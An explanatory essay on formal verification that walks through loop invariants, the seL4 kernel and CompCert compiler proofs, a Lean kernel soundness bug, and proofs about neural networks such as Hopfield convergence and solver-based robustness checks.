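# Proving software correct and proving things about trained neural networks

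## What does it mean to prove something about a program or a network?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a computer system will do. Its best-known successes are seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C. In both cases, people spent years writing machine-checkable proofs that each part of the code works. Nobody has done the same for a trained neural network, the kind of system behind today's AI models, although a network is also a computation that runs on ordinary hardware. A very small program is enough to show what a proof about a program consists of.

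Programmers usually gain confidence in software by running it on examples. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this with a single line of C that divides the smaller of two whole numbers, $x$ and $y$, by the larger. Two tests ($x=4, y=2$ and $x=8, y=16$) cover every line and branch, and both pass. But the program divides by zero on $x=0, y=-1$ and on $x=-1, y=0$. Any careful tester would spot this in one line of code, but in a large program nobody can be sure of having thought of every input that might cause a failure, whereas a proof covers all inputs.

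A proof also needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do. The specification for a program that returns the largest of four numbers has two clauses: the result is at least as large as each of the four, and the result is one of the four. If the numbers run from 0 to 63 and the second clause is missing, a program that always returns 63 is provably correct.

Bigger specifications have the same weakness, and it is harder to see. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude, a general-purpose AI model, rewrote the compression library zlib and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file under a gigabyte or so. But a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both left the data untouched would also satisfy this specification, since it doesn't require the compressed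 file to be smaller. One way to avoid this problem, which de Moura recommends, is to write a slow program that is obviously right, use it as the specification, and prove that the fast program always gives the same answer.

### The largest of four numbers

The four numbers are $a[1]$ to $a[4]$. The program below stores its answer in $m$ and its current position in $i$. It is a four-number version of a program for lists of any length from *Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012).

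```
m := a[1]
i := 1
until i = 4:
    i := i + 1
    if a[i] > m then m := a[i]
return m
```

A test on the single input 17, 5, 42, 8 sets $m$ to 17, 17, 42 and 42 in turn, and the program returns 42.

Loops complicate proofs about programs because the same lines run repeatedly with different values in the variables. The standard solution, which goes back to Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare in the 1960s, is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step of the program preserves. Here the invariant is "the stored value is the largest seen so far", or in symbols $m = \max(a[1..i])$, together with the fact that $i$ stays between 1 and 4. Three checks then prove the program correct.

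1. The invariant holds at the start. At that point $i = 1$ and $m = a[1]$, and the largest of a single number is that number.
2. Each pass through the loop preserves it. Suppose that $m = \max(a[1..i])$ and that $i$ has not yet reached 4. The pass moves $i$ along by one and compares $m$ with the new number. The largest of the first $i+1$ numbers is the larger of two things, the largest of the first $i$ and the new one: $\max(a[1..i+1]) = \max(\max(a[1..i]),\ a[i+1])$. The "if" line leaves exactly that value in $m$. And since $i$ was below 4 before the pass, it is at most 4 afterwards.
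3. On exit, the invariant gives the specification. The loop stops only when $i = 4$. The invariant still holds, so $m = \max(a[1..4])$, which is at least as large as each of the four numbers and is one of them.

These checks show only that the answer is right if the loop stops. It does stop, because $4 - i$ starts at 3, falls by one on every pass and cannot go below zero.

The same pattern works for any loop. In Hoare's notation, $\{P\}\ C\ \{Q\}$ means that if $P$ is true before the code $C$ runs, and $C$ finishes, then $Q$ is true afterwards. The rule is

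$$\frac{\{P\}\ \text{Init}\ \{Inv\} \qquad \{Inv \wedge \neg Exit\}\ \text{Body}\ \{Inv\}}{\{P\}\ \text{loop}\ \{Inv \wedge Exit\}}$$

The first two checks, written above the line, establish the conclusion below it, that the invariant and the exit condition are both true when the loop ends. The third check is that these two facts together imply the specification.

The argument doesn't depend on particular values such as 17 or 42, and it hardly uses the 4. The proof for a list of a million numbers is the same length, even though the program takes longer to run.

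### Where the invariant comes from

Most true statements about this loop are useless as invariants. "$m$ is one of the numbers seen so far" stays true on every pass, but at the end it does not establish which one. "$m$ is the largest of all four" would complete the proof, but it is usually false at the start. The useful invariant lies between these two and expresses the programmer's idea in writing the loop, which is to keep the largest number so far and replace it when a larger one turns up. Furia and colleagues describe an invariant as a loosened version of the goal, and here replacing the fixed 4 with the changing $i$ gives "$m$ is the largest of the first $i$ numbers." They also report, with evident sympathy, the view of "some people" that nobody understands a loop without knowing its invariant.

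Two programs with the same specification can have different invariants. Furia and colleagues give a second program for the same task, which puts a marker at each end of the list, discards the smaller of the two marked numbers by moving that marker inwards, and repeats until the markers meet. Its specification is word for word the same, but its invariant is that the largest number between the markers is the largest number in the whole list. The first program's invariant cannot be stated for this program, which has no stored value $m$. The invariant depends on the method, so a person who knows only the task still has to find out which method the program uses.

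Traditionally, the programmer or whoever is doing the verification finds the invariants. Software can now infer many of them too. For simpler protocols (rules by which several computers coordinate), de Moura reports that the coding agent Claude Code finds most of the auxiliary invariants within minutes. But somebody designed those protocols, for reasons the agent could recover.

### Who checks the proof

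A reader can check the four-number proof by eye, but a proof about thousands of lines of code is far too long for that. Proof assistants, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, are programs that check every step of a proof written by a person or an AI. The result is a formal proof, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

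A small part of the proof assistant, called the kernel, checks the proof. De Moura, who created Lean, estimates that a suitable kernel needs a few thousand lines of code. Mistakes outside the kernel do no harm, because it rejects invalid steps, whether a person or an AI produced them. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) defends an older kernel design by Robin Milner, in which theorems can be created only by rules of inference kept in a protected part of the program. Lean instead records the whole proof as an object, which a second, independently written kernel can check again.

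Kernels are software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly out-of-date copy of the independent checker nanoda. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the failure to two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

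Paulson takes the episode as evidence against second checkers, and knows of no case in which one caught an error that the first kernel had let through. De Moura reads it the other way: the false proof needed a separate bug in each program, and nanoda's developers had already repaired theirs. De Moura seems to have the better of this particular case, since a current copy of nanoda would have stopped the proof. Lean has in any event added more checkers. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, it now comes with four additional kernels, and Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. (Lean's official kernel checks that proof, so the circle does not quite close.)

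Even a sound kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, which is the same problem as with the program above that always returns 63. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, but insists that a successful check still provides real information.

In interactive theorem proving, the author builds a proof in a proof assistant, supplying ideas such as the invariants, the intermediate results and the order in which to tackle them, and the machine checks the proof. Klein and colleagues note that this takes human creativity, but that the method is not restricted to particular kinds of property or to systems with a manageable number of states. An automatic solver takes a system and a property from the user and searches for the answer unaided. De Moura, who created the widely used solver Z3, complains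 that such push-button tools return a pass or a fail with nothing in between for an author to learn from, and that proofs relying on them often break when the solver changes.

In practice the two approaches mix. Furia and colleagues used Boogie, an automated program prover, to check nearly all of the 21 algorithms in their survey. Boogie ran the checks without help, but the researchers had written the invariants beforehand.

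Programs can be verified despite general undecidability results, because those results rule out a single procedure that settles such questions for every possible program. A verification project needs a proof about only one program, which its developers can design with the proof in mind. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, but Klein and colleagues proved that every call to the seL4 kernel terminates.

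### A network for the same task

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small neural networks to pick the largest of four numbers. Each number is between 0 and 63 and is a token, the unit of input for this kind of network.

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds these numbers using its weights, which are numbers set during training. Many networks also apply a function called ReLU between multiplications, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a step like this, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Transformers, the design behind language models, also use a component called attention. For each position in the input, attention computes a score for every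 position it can draw on, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and blends information from those positions in those proportions. At the end, the network produces a number called a logit for each possible answer, and the answer with the largest logit is its output.

The networks of Gross and colleagues are about as small as transformers get. Each has one attention layer, no ReLU, and 8,320 weights. Training starts from random weights and proceeds by gradient descent. Each step works out, for every weight, which small change would reduce the error on a batch of examples, then changes all the weights slightly in that direction. Training took 3,000 steps and less than an hour of processor time, using fewer than 2.5% of the possible inputs. The trained networks give the right answer on 99.92% of all possible inputs, on average.

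After training, the weights no longer change, and anyone with the file can read every one of them. The network is then a fixed mathematical object, a long formula made of additions, multiplications and exponentials. "This network is right on at least 99% of inputs" is a theorem or it is false, exactly as for a statement about the loop. With four tokens the question is even easy to settle. There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, so one can run the network on all of them and count. Gross and colleagues set this out as a proof of a lower bound $b$ on the average score,

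$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\text{score}\,] \ge b,$$

where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The written part takes two sentences, since the count and the accuracy are equal by definition. The rest of the proof is the record of the computation, about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations.

The theorem is weaker than the one about the loop. At 99.92% accuracy, the average network is wrong on roughly 13,000 inputs, so "always returns the largest number" is false of it and cannot be proved. The specification has to be a bound on accuracy instead. The theorem also describes the network as an exact formula, which differs slightly from the network as it runs because computers round the results of arithmetic on fractions. Gross and colleagues write down the two extra bounds that would connect these versions but leave proving the bounds for later. Rounding doesn't affect the loop, because it only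 compares whole numbers.

A worse problem with enumeration is the amount of computation it takes. Every additional token multiplies the number of inputs by 64. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that checking every input would take $2^{148}$ operations, about $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The loop's proof covers 20 numbers without any changes because it rests on a reason why the method works. Even if the network had answered all sixteen million inputs correctly, those answers would not supply a reason that applied to other inputs.

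The loop's invariant doesn't apply to the network, which has no stored value $m$ or position $i$ and makes no passes through the list. As the program with two markers showed, knowing the task does not reveal the method. A loop's programmer can explain the method, but gradient descent set the network's 8,320 weights by gradually reducing an error, and no person had a reason for choosing any of them. An invariant for the network would have to come from somewhere else.

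## How were seL4 and CompCert proved correct?

People supplied the invariants for the seL4 and CompCert proofs. Many of these invariants formalized ideas the designers already had in mind when they wrote the code. People discovered others only when they tried to finish a proof and couldn't.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware. (The kernel of a proof assistant is a different thing with the same name.) A mistake in it can damage anything else on the machine, so its designers kept it as small as they could. It schedules threads, which are roughly running programs, passes messages between them, manages memory and checks permissions. Device drivers run outside it like any other program. When Klein and colleagues announced the proof in 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines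 of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, and the other 1,200 start up the machine.

The proof assistant Isabelle holds three descriptions of this kernel, and the scheduler shows how they differ.

The 4,900-line abstract specification describes what the kernel does but not how. Its entry for scheduling requires only that the kernel collect all the runnable threads and switch either to any one of them or to the idle thread, which does nothing. By itself, this entry would permit a scheduler that always idles, so it is somewhat loose in the same way as the specification that "always return 63" satisfies.

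The 13,000-line executable specification defines how the kernel carries out its operations. At this level, the scheduler searches a set of queues, one for each priority, from the highest priority down, and threads of equal priority take turns. The team wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and used a tool to translate it into Isabelle. The kernel programmers could run the prototype on simulated hardware with real programs on top of it, and the verifiers got definitions they could reason about.

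The third description is the C code. Programmers translated the Haskell prototype into C by hand, partly for speed and partly because Haskell programs need a support system much bigger than the kernel. The first version took three weeks. A proof about C code also needs an exact mathematical definition of what C programs do, including how the bytes of a number are arranged in memory, so the team built one for a large subset of the language.

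### Refinement

Refinement connects the layers. A concrete system refines an abstract one if everything it can do is something the abstract description allows. This is a claim about every possible run of the kernel, however long, and the proof reduces it to a claim about single steps. The verifiers choose a relation $R$ that links each concrete state $s$ to the abstract states $\sigma$ it can represent. They check that $R$ links the starting states, and then they prove that

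$$R(\sigma, s)\ \text{ and }\ s \to s' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{there is a } \sigma' \text{ with } \sigma \to \sigma' \text{ and } R(\sigma', s').$$

In words, if the two systems match and the concrete one takes a step, the abstract one can take a step that makes them match again. $R$ works like the invariant of the four-number loop, except that it relates two systems.

Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. In their model, a user program may do anything to the memory it can reach, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel or subvert it with a buffer overflow.

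### An invariant for the ready queue

When seL4's scheduler switches to the thread at the front of a queue, the abstract specification must allow the same switch. Apart from the idle thread, the specification allows switches only to runnable threads, so proving the scheduler correct requires proving that this thread is runnable.

In 2009 it was easy to prove that the scheduler chose a thread that could run, because the code checked this directly. The kernel used an old trick of leaving a thread in the ready queue when it stopped to wait for a message, since it would probably wake up soon. The scheduler therefore tested each thread it came to, removed the blocked ones and stopped at the first that could run. This is fast on average, but in the worst case the scheduler has to work through nearly every thread in the system, which makes it unsuitable for a machine that must respond by a deadline.

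Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe the redesign. Blocked threads no longer sit in the queue, and a thread that wakes up while messages are passing does not go back in straight away, because it may soon block again. When a time slice ends, the scheduler has at most one thread to tidy up. The new design brought with it a new invariant:

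$$\text{every thread in the ready queue is runnable.}$$

The designers needed this to remove the open-ended search. The proof also relies on this to show that the abstract specification lets the kernel run the thread at the front of the queue, which the search used to guarantee.

The invariant is one line long, but proving it took a lot of work because everything the kernel does must preserve it, including code that has nothing to do with scheduling but might accidentally overwrite a pointer in the queue. The redesign affected almost every interaction with the scheduler and broke a few older invariants. Verifying the redesign took nine person-months.

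seL4 has more than 150 invariants, and most of them depend on others. A good example is the group that makes deletion safe. Programs hold capabilities, which are tokens that permit them to use particular objects in the kernel, and the kernel keeps a family tree of which capability came from which. Before it reuses a block of memory, nothing anywhere may still refer to an object in that block. Searching the whole system would be slow, so the kernel only looks at whether the capability for the block has any children in the tree. Three invariants explain why this is enough:

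1. If an object contains references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
2. Any capability to an object inside the block is a descendant of the block's own capability.
3. If one object refers to another, the second contains a reference that leads back to the first.

If the block's capability has no children, then by (2) no capabilities to the objects inside the block exist, so by (1) those objects contain no references, and by (3) nothing refers to them. Checking one pointer is therefore enough to rule out references to these objects from anywhere in memory.

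### Designing a kernel for proof

seL4's verifiers worked alongside the kernel's designers, who made many decisions with the proof in mind.

Most seL4 kernel calls first check their arguments and permissions without changing anything, then carry out the operation in steps that cannot fail, so the programmers didn't have to write or verify code to undo a half-finished operation. Interrupts are mostly off while the kernel runs, and it checks for waiting ones only at a few chosen points. Otherwise an interrupt could arrive while an invariant was temporarily false, for example halfway through adding an item to a linked list. The top-level shared data consists of five arrays, two integers and four pointers. Code outside the kernel decides how to allocate memory, and the kernel only has to carry out those decisions. The programmers also avoided some features of C, including "goto" and taking the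 address of a local variable.

These restrictions slow seL4 only slightly in ordinary use. By 2014, the verified version of its fastest message-passing route took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly code in OKL4, a related kernel, on the same hardware. The restrictions had a larger effect on interrupt response times. Klein and colleagues accepted worst-case delays about ten times longer than seemed achievable, because adding interrupt points would have required more invariants, most of them hard to prove.

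### What the proof cost

The seL4 proof was 200,000 lines of Isabelle in 2009, including libraries and tools. Published figures for the effort range from 11 to 25 person-years, mostly because they count different things. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives a total of 25 person-years, and Trustworthy Systems gives a separate total that happens to be the same.

| Person-years | What the figure counts | Source |
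|---|---|---|
| 11 | Proofs specific to seL4 | Klein and colleagues |
| about 12 | The kernel verification itself, in a later count | Klein |
| about 20 | The 11 above, plus 9 on general tools and libraries | Klein and colleagues |
| about 25 | The whole verification project, including exploratory work and models nobody used in the end | Klein |
| about 25 | Design, documentation, implementation and verification | Trustworthy Systems |

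Designing and programming the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proofs specific to it took 11. About 8 of those 11 were spent showing that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and 80% of that work, or over six person-years, was on invariants. Proving that the C code matches the executable specification took less than 3 person-years, and the team did this without proving any invariants about the C code.

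Klein and colleagues estimated that proving another such kernel correct with the same methods would take only 6 person-years. The first kernel and its proof together cost $362 per line of code, according to the 2014 account. The usual alternative for critical software, a high-level security certificate, costs $1,000 per line by the industry's rule of thumb and provides weaker assurance. But verification was still about five times as expensive as ordinary good engineering, according to *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues.

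The verification also found 144 bugs in the C code, on top of 16 found earlier through student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another processor, before verification began in earnest. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places that somebody had forgotten to update. For example, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal "no interrupt", but one part of the code checked for zero instead. Many of these bugs could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. None was a flaw in an algorithm, because the team had already found those while proving the design. That earlier stage had led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half of the changes were related to bugs, and the rest made the proof easier.

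A proof also needs maintenance, and the effort depends more on how many invariants a change disturbs than on how many lines it alters. Small optimisations were easy to verify again. One new system call, which bundled a few existing ones, took a day to write and less than a week to prove. Adding interrupts and full memory management took 1.5 to 2 person-years of new proof. Adding reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a message, changed less than 5% of the code. But the kernel now created and deleted capabilities in the middle of other operations, which the existing proofs had assumed never happened. Repairing those proofs took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

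### Security and machine code

A kernel that implements its specification perfectly can still be insecure if the specification is insecure, so the seL4 team also proved security properties. One was integrity, which means that a program cannot change data without permission. Another was that programs cannot acquire permissions they shouldn't have. Proving both took only 7.4 person-months, because the team could prove them about the short abstract specification and then use refinement to show that they also hold for the C code.

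Confidentiality, which means that a program cannot learn things without permission, took 40.7 person-months. It doesn't automatically survive refinement. Suppose the specification allows a public variable $v_1$ to become either 0 or 1, and the code sets it like this, where $v_2$ is secret:

```
if v2 ≠ 0 then v1 := 0 else v1 := 1
```

The code does only what the specification allows, yet anyone who reads $v_1$ learns something about $v_2$. A specification that leaves a choice open can therefore hide a leak. The team had to write a version of the abstract specification without such choices and update the refinement proof to match. They also changed the scheduler, because its choice of what to run next could carry information from one part of the system to another.

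The 2009 proof covered seL4 down to its C code and assumed that the compiler, GCC, translated that code correctly. To remove this assumption, the team tried compiling seL4 with the verified compiler CompCert, but the kernel crashed. The linker scripts, which control how the compiled pieces fit together, depended on GCC behavior that the C standard doesn't guarantee, which was easy to fix. A more basic obstacle is that CompCert's theorem covers only programs that follow the C standard, and kernel programmers break the standard on purpose, for example by treating integers as memory addresses.

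So the team checked GCC's output directly. They translated each function of the compiled kernel into logic and used automatic solvers to show that it refined the corresponding C function. This took about two person-years and worked for all the originally verified functions at GCC's first optimisation level, except for the small routines that access the hardware directly.

By the time *Provably Trustworthy Systems* was published, the seL4 proofs had grown to over 600,000 lines. They assume that the hardware works as described, that the assembly and start-up code is correct, and that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly. The check of the compiled code also relies on solvers and translation tools. The proofs don't cover timing, so information might still leak from one program to another through how long operations take.

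These assumptions matter in practice. The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, despite continued testing and use. Over the same period, it has found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including start-up code, and in assumptions about hardware and compilers.

### What a compiler has to preserve

CompCert's theorem covers every program the compiler might be given. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy calls the property it proves semantic preservation. Let $S$ be a source program and $C$ the compiled version, and write $S \Downarrow B$ if $S$ can have behaviour $B$. A behaviour records whether the program finishes, runs forever or goes wrong, along with all its inputs and outputs.

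The simplest demand would be that $S$ and $C$ have exactly the same behaviours, but this is too strict. The C language leaves some things open, such as the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression, and a compiler has to pick one. A compiler may also delete a calculation whose result is never used. If that calculation would have divided by zero, the compiled program runs happily where the original would have gone wrong. The theorem therefore is

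$$S \text{ cannot go wrong} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad (\forall B.\ \ C \Downarrow B \ \Longrightarrow\ S \Downarrow B).$$

This is refinement again, with the source program $S$ as the specification. The theorem guarantees nothing about the compiled code $C$ if $S$ can go wrong, and it doesn't guarantee that compilation will succeed. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejects every program would count as verified, "although useless".

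Leroy proved the implication in the opposite direction, that every behaviour of $S$ other than going wrong is also a behaviour of $C$. This is easier, because the proof can follow $S$ one step at a time. In general it is also weaker, since $C$ might have extra behaviours. But CompCert's machine language is deterministic, so with the same responses from the outside world $C$ has only one behaviour, which must be the one it shares with $S$.

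### One pass of the compiler

CompCert translates C into assembly language for the PowerPC processor in 14 passes, using eight intermediate languages along the way. The early passes simplify loops and remove types. Later ones choose machine instructions, arrange them in a graph, optimise them, assign variables to the processor's registers, flatten the graph into a list and lay out memory for function calls. Leroy proved each pass correct separately and then combined the proofs, as Klein and colleagues did with their layers. The compiler's design is deliberately old-fashioned, and Leroy describes it as "textbook compiler technology from the early 1990's".

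Register allocation is a good pass to look at closely. A program can use any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage, so variables have to share. Take this fragment, whose input is $x$:

```
1: a := x + 1
2: b := a * 2
3: c := b + x
4: return c
```

Two registers are enough, because the compiler can keep $x$ in R2 and put $a$, $b$ and $c$ one after another in R1. A variable is "live" if the program may still read its current value.

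| After line | Variables in the original | R1 | R2 | Live variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | x = 5 | – | 5 | x |
| 1 | x = 5, a = 6 | 6 | 5 | a, x |
| 2 | x = 5, a = 6, b = 12 | 12 | 5 | b, x |
| 3 | x = 5, a = 6, b = 12, c = 17 | 17 | 5 | c |

The proof needs a relation between the original program and the compiled one that holds after every step. The first guess might be that each variable equals the contents of its register. This fails after line 2, where $a$ is 6 and R1 contains 12. It doesn't matter, though, because nothing reads $a$ again. Leroy's relation takes this into account. If $\varphi(v)$ is the register assigned to $v$, then

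$$\text{value of } v = \text{contents of } \varphi(v) \quad \text{for every variable } v \text{ that is live at this point.}$$

Suppose this holds before an instruction that calculates a new value for a variable $r$. The instruction reads its inputs, so they are live and their registers contain the right values. The compiled instruction therefore gets the same result and puts it in $\varphi(r)$. Any other variable that is live afterwards was also live before, so its register was correct. The compiler never lets it share a register with $r$ while both are live, so the new result can't have overwritten it, and the relation holds again. (If $r$ is not live afterwards, the compiler drops the instruction.) The other kinds of instruction need similar arguments. The part of the compiler that picks the registers is unproved, but a small verified program checks its choices.

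Here the two programs move in lock-step. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, explains that many passes need a looser match because they add or remove instructions. One step of the source program may then correspond to no steps of the compiled one. On its own, this would let a source program that runs forever "match" a compiled program that never does anything. CompCert prevents this with a measure, a quantity defined separately for each pass, which must fall whenever the source program takes a step and the compiled one doesn't. Like $4 - i$ in the proof that the four-number loop stops, the measure can't fall forever.

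### How large CompCert's proof is, and how well it held up

CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. The compiler accounts for 14% of the lines, definitions of the languages for 10%, and the proof for 76%, or about five lines of proof for each line of compiler. For seL4 the ratio is about 19 to one, counting only the two refinement proofs. Lines in different languages are only roughly comparable, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference between the projects. Leroy wrote the compiler in Rocq's own programming language, where code never modifies data in place, so no part of the compiler can corrupt another part's data. Nothing in it needs the system-wide protection that seL4's ready queue needs. CompCert's compiled programs still ran only 12% slower on average than those from GCC at its second optimisation level.

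Outside researchers later tested CompCert with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to catch compilers producing wrong code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, quoted by the seL4 project, reports that the development version of CompCert in early 2011 was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find such errors, despite about six years of processor time. The bugs found in the middle stages of every other compiler were absent from CompCert. This is good evidence that the theorem describes the compiler people actually run. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022) notes that CompCert has since become a commercial product that supports several kinds of processor.

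Leroy lists what a CompCert user still had to trust in 2009. The parser, which reads the C text, had no proof, and neither did the assembler and linker at the end of the process. Rocq might have a bug, and so might the tools that turn the Rocq code into a running program. Leroy considers the formal definition of C the most delicate item. If it differs from what C programmers mean by their code, CompCert could preserve a meaning they didn't intend.

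### Did the proofs follow the designers' reasoning?

CompCert's rules about live variables and shared registers come from much older compiler research. Leroy describes the "pleasant realization" that these rules are exactly the minimum the proof requires. The people who devised them already understood why register allocation works, and the proof added little to that understanding. In seL4, most C functions have a counterpart in each of the two specifications, usually with a similar structure, so the verifiers could match them piece by piece.

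But designers also believed things that were false. Among the design bugs in seL4, Klein and colleagues list "overly strong assumptions about what is true during execution". When the team added reply capabilities, some of the conditions needed to make them safe turned out not to hold. The fast route for messages seemed finished, but verification uncovered cases that it handled wrongly, and the checks added to handle them slowed it from 224 cycles to 259 before further tuning. The confidentiality proof revealed that information could pass between programs in ways that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. Most of these were not bugs, but they did determine how a secure system has to be configured. Leroy's experience was milder, but he found several simple translations that compiler writers regard as obvious "surprisingly tricky" to verify.

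This sometimes helped the designers directly. In one case, the invariants showed that an optimisation planned at 20 lines needed only one.

So the verifiers started from the designers' reasons but could correct them, and where a reason failed, the team could change the kernel. Neither project began with finished code whose authors were unavailable. The check of seL4's machine code came closest to this, because GCC's developers took no part and solvers did most of the checking. Even there, the solvers compared each compiled function with C code that the team already understood, using invariants from the earlier proof. The check also became harder the more GCC rearranged the code. At the second optimisation level, which seL4 normally uses, it had succeeded for 214 of 266 functions by 2014. Most of the rest involved hardware instructions outside the model, and Klein and colleagues expected to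 fix the 13 outright failures by improving the tool.

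## What have proof assistants established about neural networks?

Researchers have used proof assistants to prove many theorems about neural networks, covering four subjects: a type of network regardless of its weights, the software that runs or checks networks, one particular set of weights, and a physical system that contains a network. Hardly any of these theorems depend on knowing how a trained network gets its answers.

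### Theorems that hold for any weights

A Hopfield network, a design from 1982, stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. Each neuron $u$ has a value $a_u$ of 1 or −1. The weight $w_{uv}$ between two neurons is the same in both directions, and no neuron connects to itself. The network updates one neuron at a time. To update $u$, it multiplies the value of each other neuron $v$ by $w_{uv}$, adds the results, and sets $a_u$ to 1 if the sum reaches a threshold $\theta_u$ and to −1 otherwise.

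Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025), in *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, proved in Lean that this process always settles down. The standard argument uses a quantity called the energy:

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{u \ne v} w_{uv}\,a_u a_v + \sum_u \theta_u a_u.$$

If an update changes $a_u$ to $a_u'$, the energy changes by $-(a_u' - a_u)(\text{sum}_u - \theta_u)$. The update rule gives the two brackets the same sign or makes one of them zero, so the energy never rises. If a neuron changes and the energy stays the same, that neuron must have gone from −1 to 1, which cannot happen forever. There are finitely many states, so the changes must stop. The energy is used here to prove termination, as $4 - i$ was for the four-number loop.

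Formalizing this in Lean exposed a condition that textbooks leave out. The update order has to be fair, because an order that never reaches some neuron can leave the network in an unstable state.

Cipollina and colleagues also proved that Hebbian learning, a rule for setting the weights, stores patterns correctly. For a single pattern $p$, the rule sets $w_{uv} = p_u p_v$. With $n$ neurons and all thresholds at zero, the weighted sum for neuron $u$ is $(n-1)\,p_u$. This has the same sign as $p_u$, so no neuron changes and the pattern is stable. The proof is short because a person chose the formula for the weights, and stability follows directly from that formula.

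The rest of the 16,000 lines mostly concern Boltzmann machines, which update their neurons at random, and the probability theory needed to show that they converge to a unique distribution. The convergence results apply equally to a network that has learned something useful and to one with arbitrary weights. Gradient descent doesn't produce a formula for the weights like the Hebbian one.

### How a solver proves something about particular weights

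Most proofs about particular trained weights come from automatic solvers, not from proof assistants. The usual property is local robustness, which means that a small change to one given input cannot change the network's answer. For a network $f$, an input $x$ and a distance $\varepsilon$, it requires that

$$|x_i' - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x') \text{ and } f(x) \text{ have the same largest logit.}$$

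For an image classifier, the $x_i$ are pixel values. The property matters because image classifiers often change their answers after alterations too small for a person to notice.

A network with two hidden neurons shows how the solvers work. It has one input $x$ and chooses between two answers, A and B:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad \text{A} = 0.5, \qquad \text{B} = h_1 + h_2.$$

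At $x = 0.1$ the logits are 0.5 and 0.1, so the network outputs A. Does it still output A for every $x$ within 0.3 of this point, from −0.2 to 0.4?

The method that needs the least computation propagates intervals through the layers. Over this range, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 0.4, and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.2. B is therefore at most 0.6, and A leads B by at least −0.1. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove that A stays ahead of B, since it allows a negative lead. It is also looser than necessary, because the method ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same input. $h_1$ reaches 0.4 only at $x = 0.4$, and $h_2$ reaches 0.2 only at $x = -0.2$, so they can't both be at their maximum.

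The solver can then split on a ReLU, treating its two cases separately:

- If $x \ge 0$, then $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = 0$. B is at most 0.4, and A leads by at least 0.1.
- If $x \le 0$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = -x$. B is at most 0.2, and A leads by at least 0.3.

Every input in the range falls under one of these cases, so the network is robust there. If the allowed distance were 0.5, the solver would find a counterexample at $x = 0.6$, where B wins.

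With $n$ undecided ReLUs there can be $2^n$ cases, so solvers avoid splitting where they can. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the region needs no split, which is one reason why small regions are easier. A solver can also get better bounds by bounding each neuron with a straight line in $x$ instead of a fixed interval. In the example, $h_1 \le \tfrac{2}{3}(x + 0.2)$ and $h_2 \le \tfrac{1}{3}(0.4 - x)$. Adding these gives $\text{B} \le \tfrac{1}{3}x + \tfrac{4}{15}$, which is at most 0.4, and this completes the proof without splitting. The best solvers combine such linear bounds with splitting and run both on graphics processors.

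A person would probably prove the example by noticing that B is the absolute value of $x$. The solver never uses this fact. It calculates a range for each neuron from the weights. These ranges play much the same role as invariants in a proof about a program, but nobody has to understand what the network is doing to find them. However, the solver has to start again for each new input or network.

### What solvers can prove now

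*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on 3,373 problems in the competition's main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

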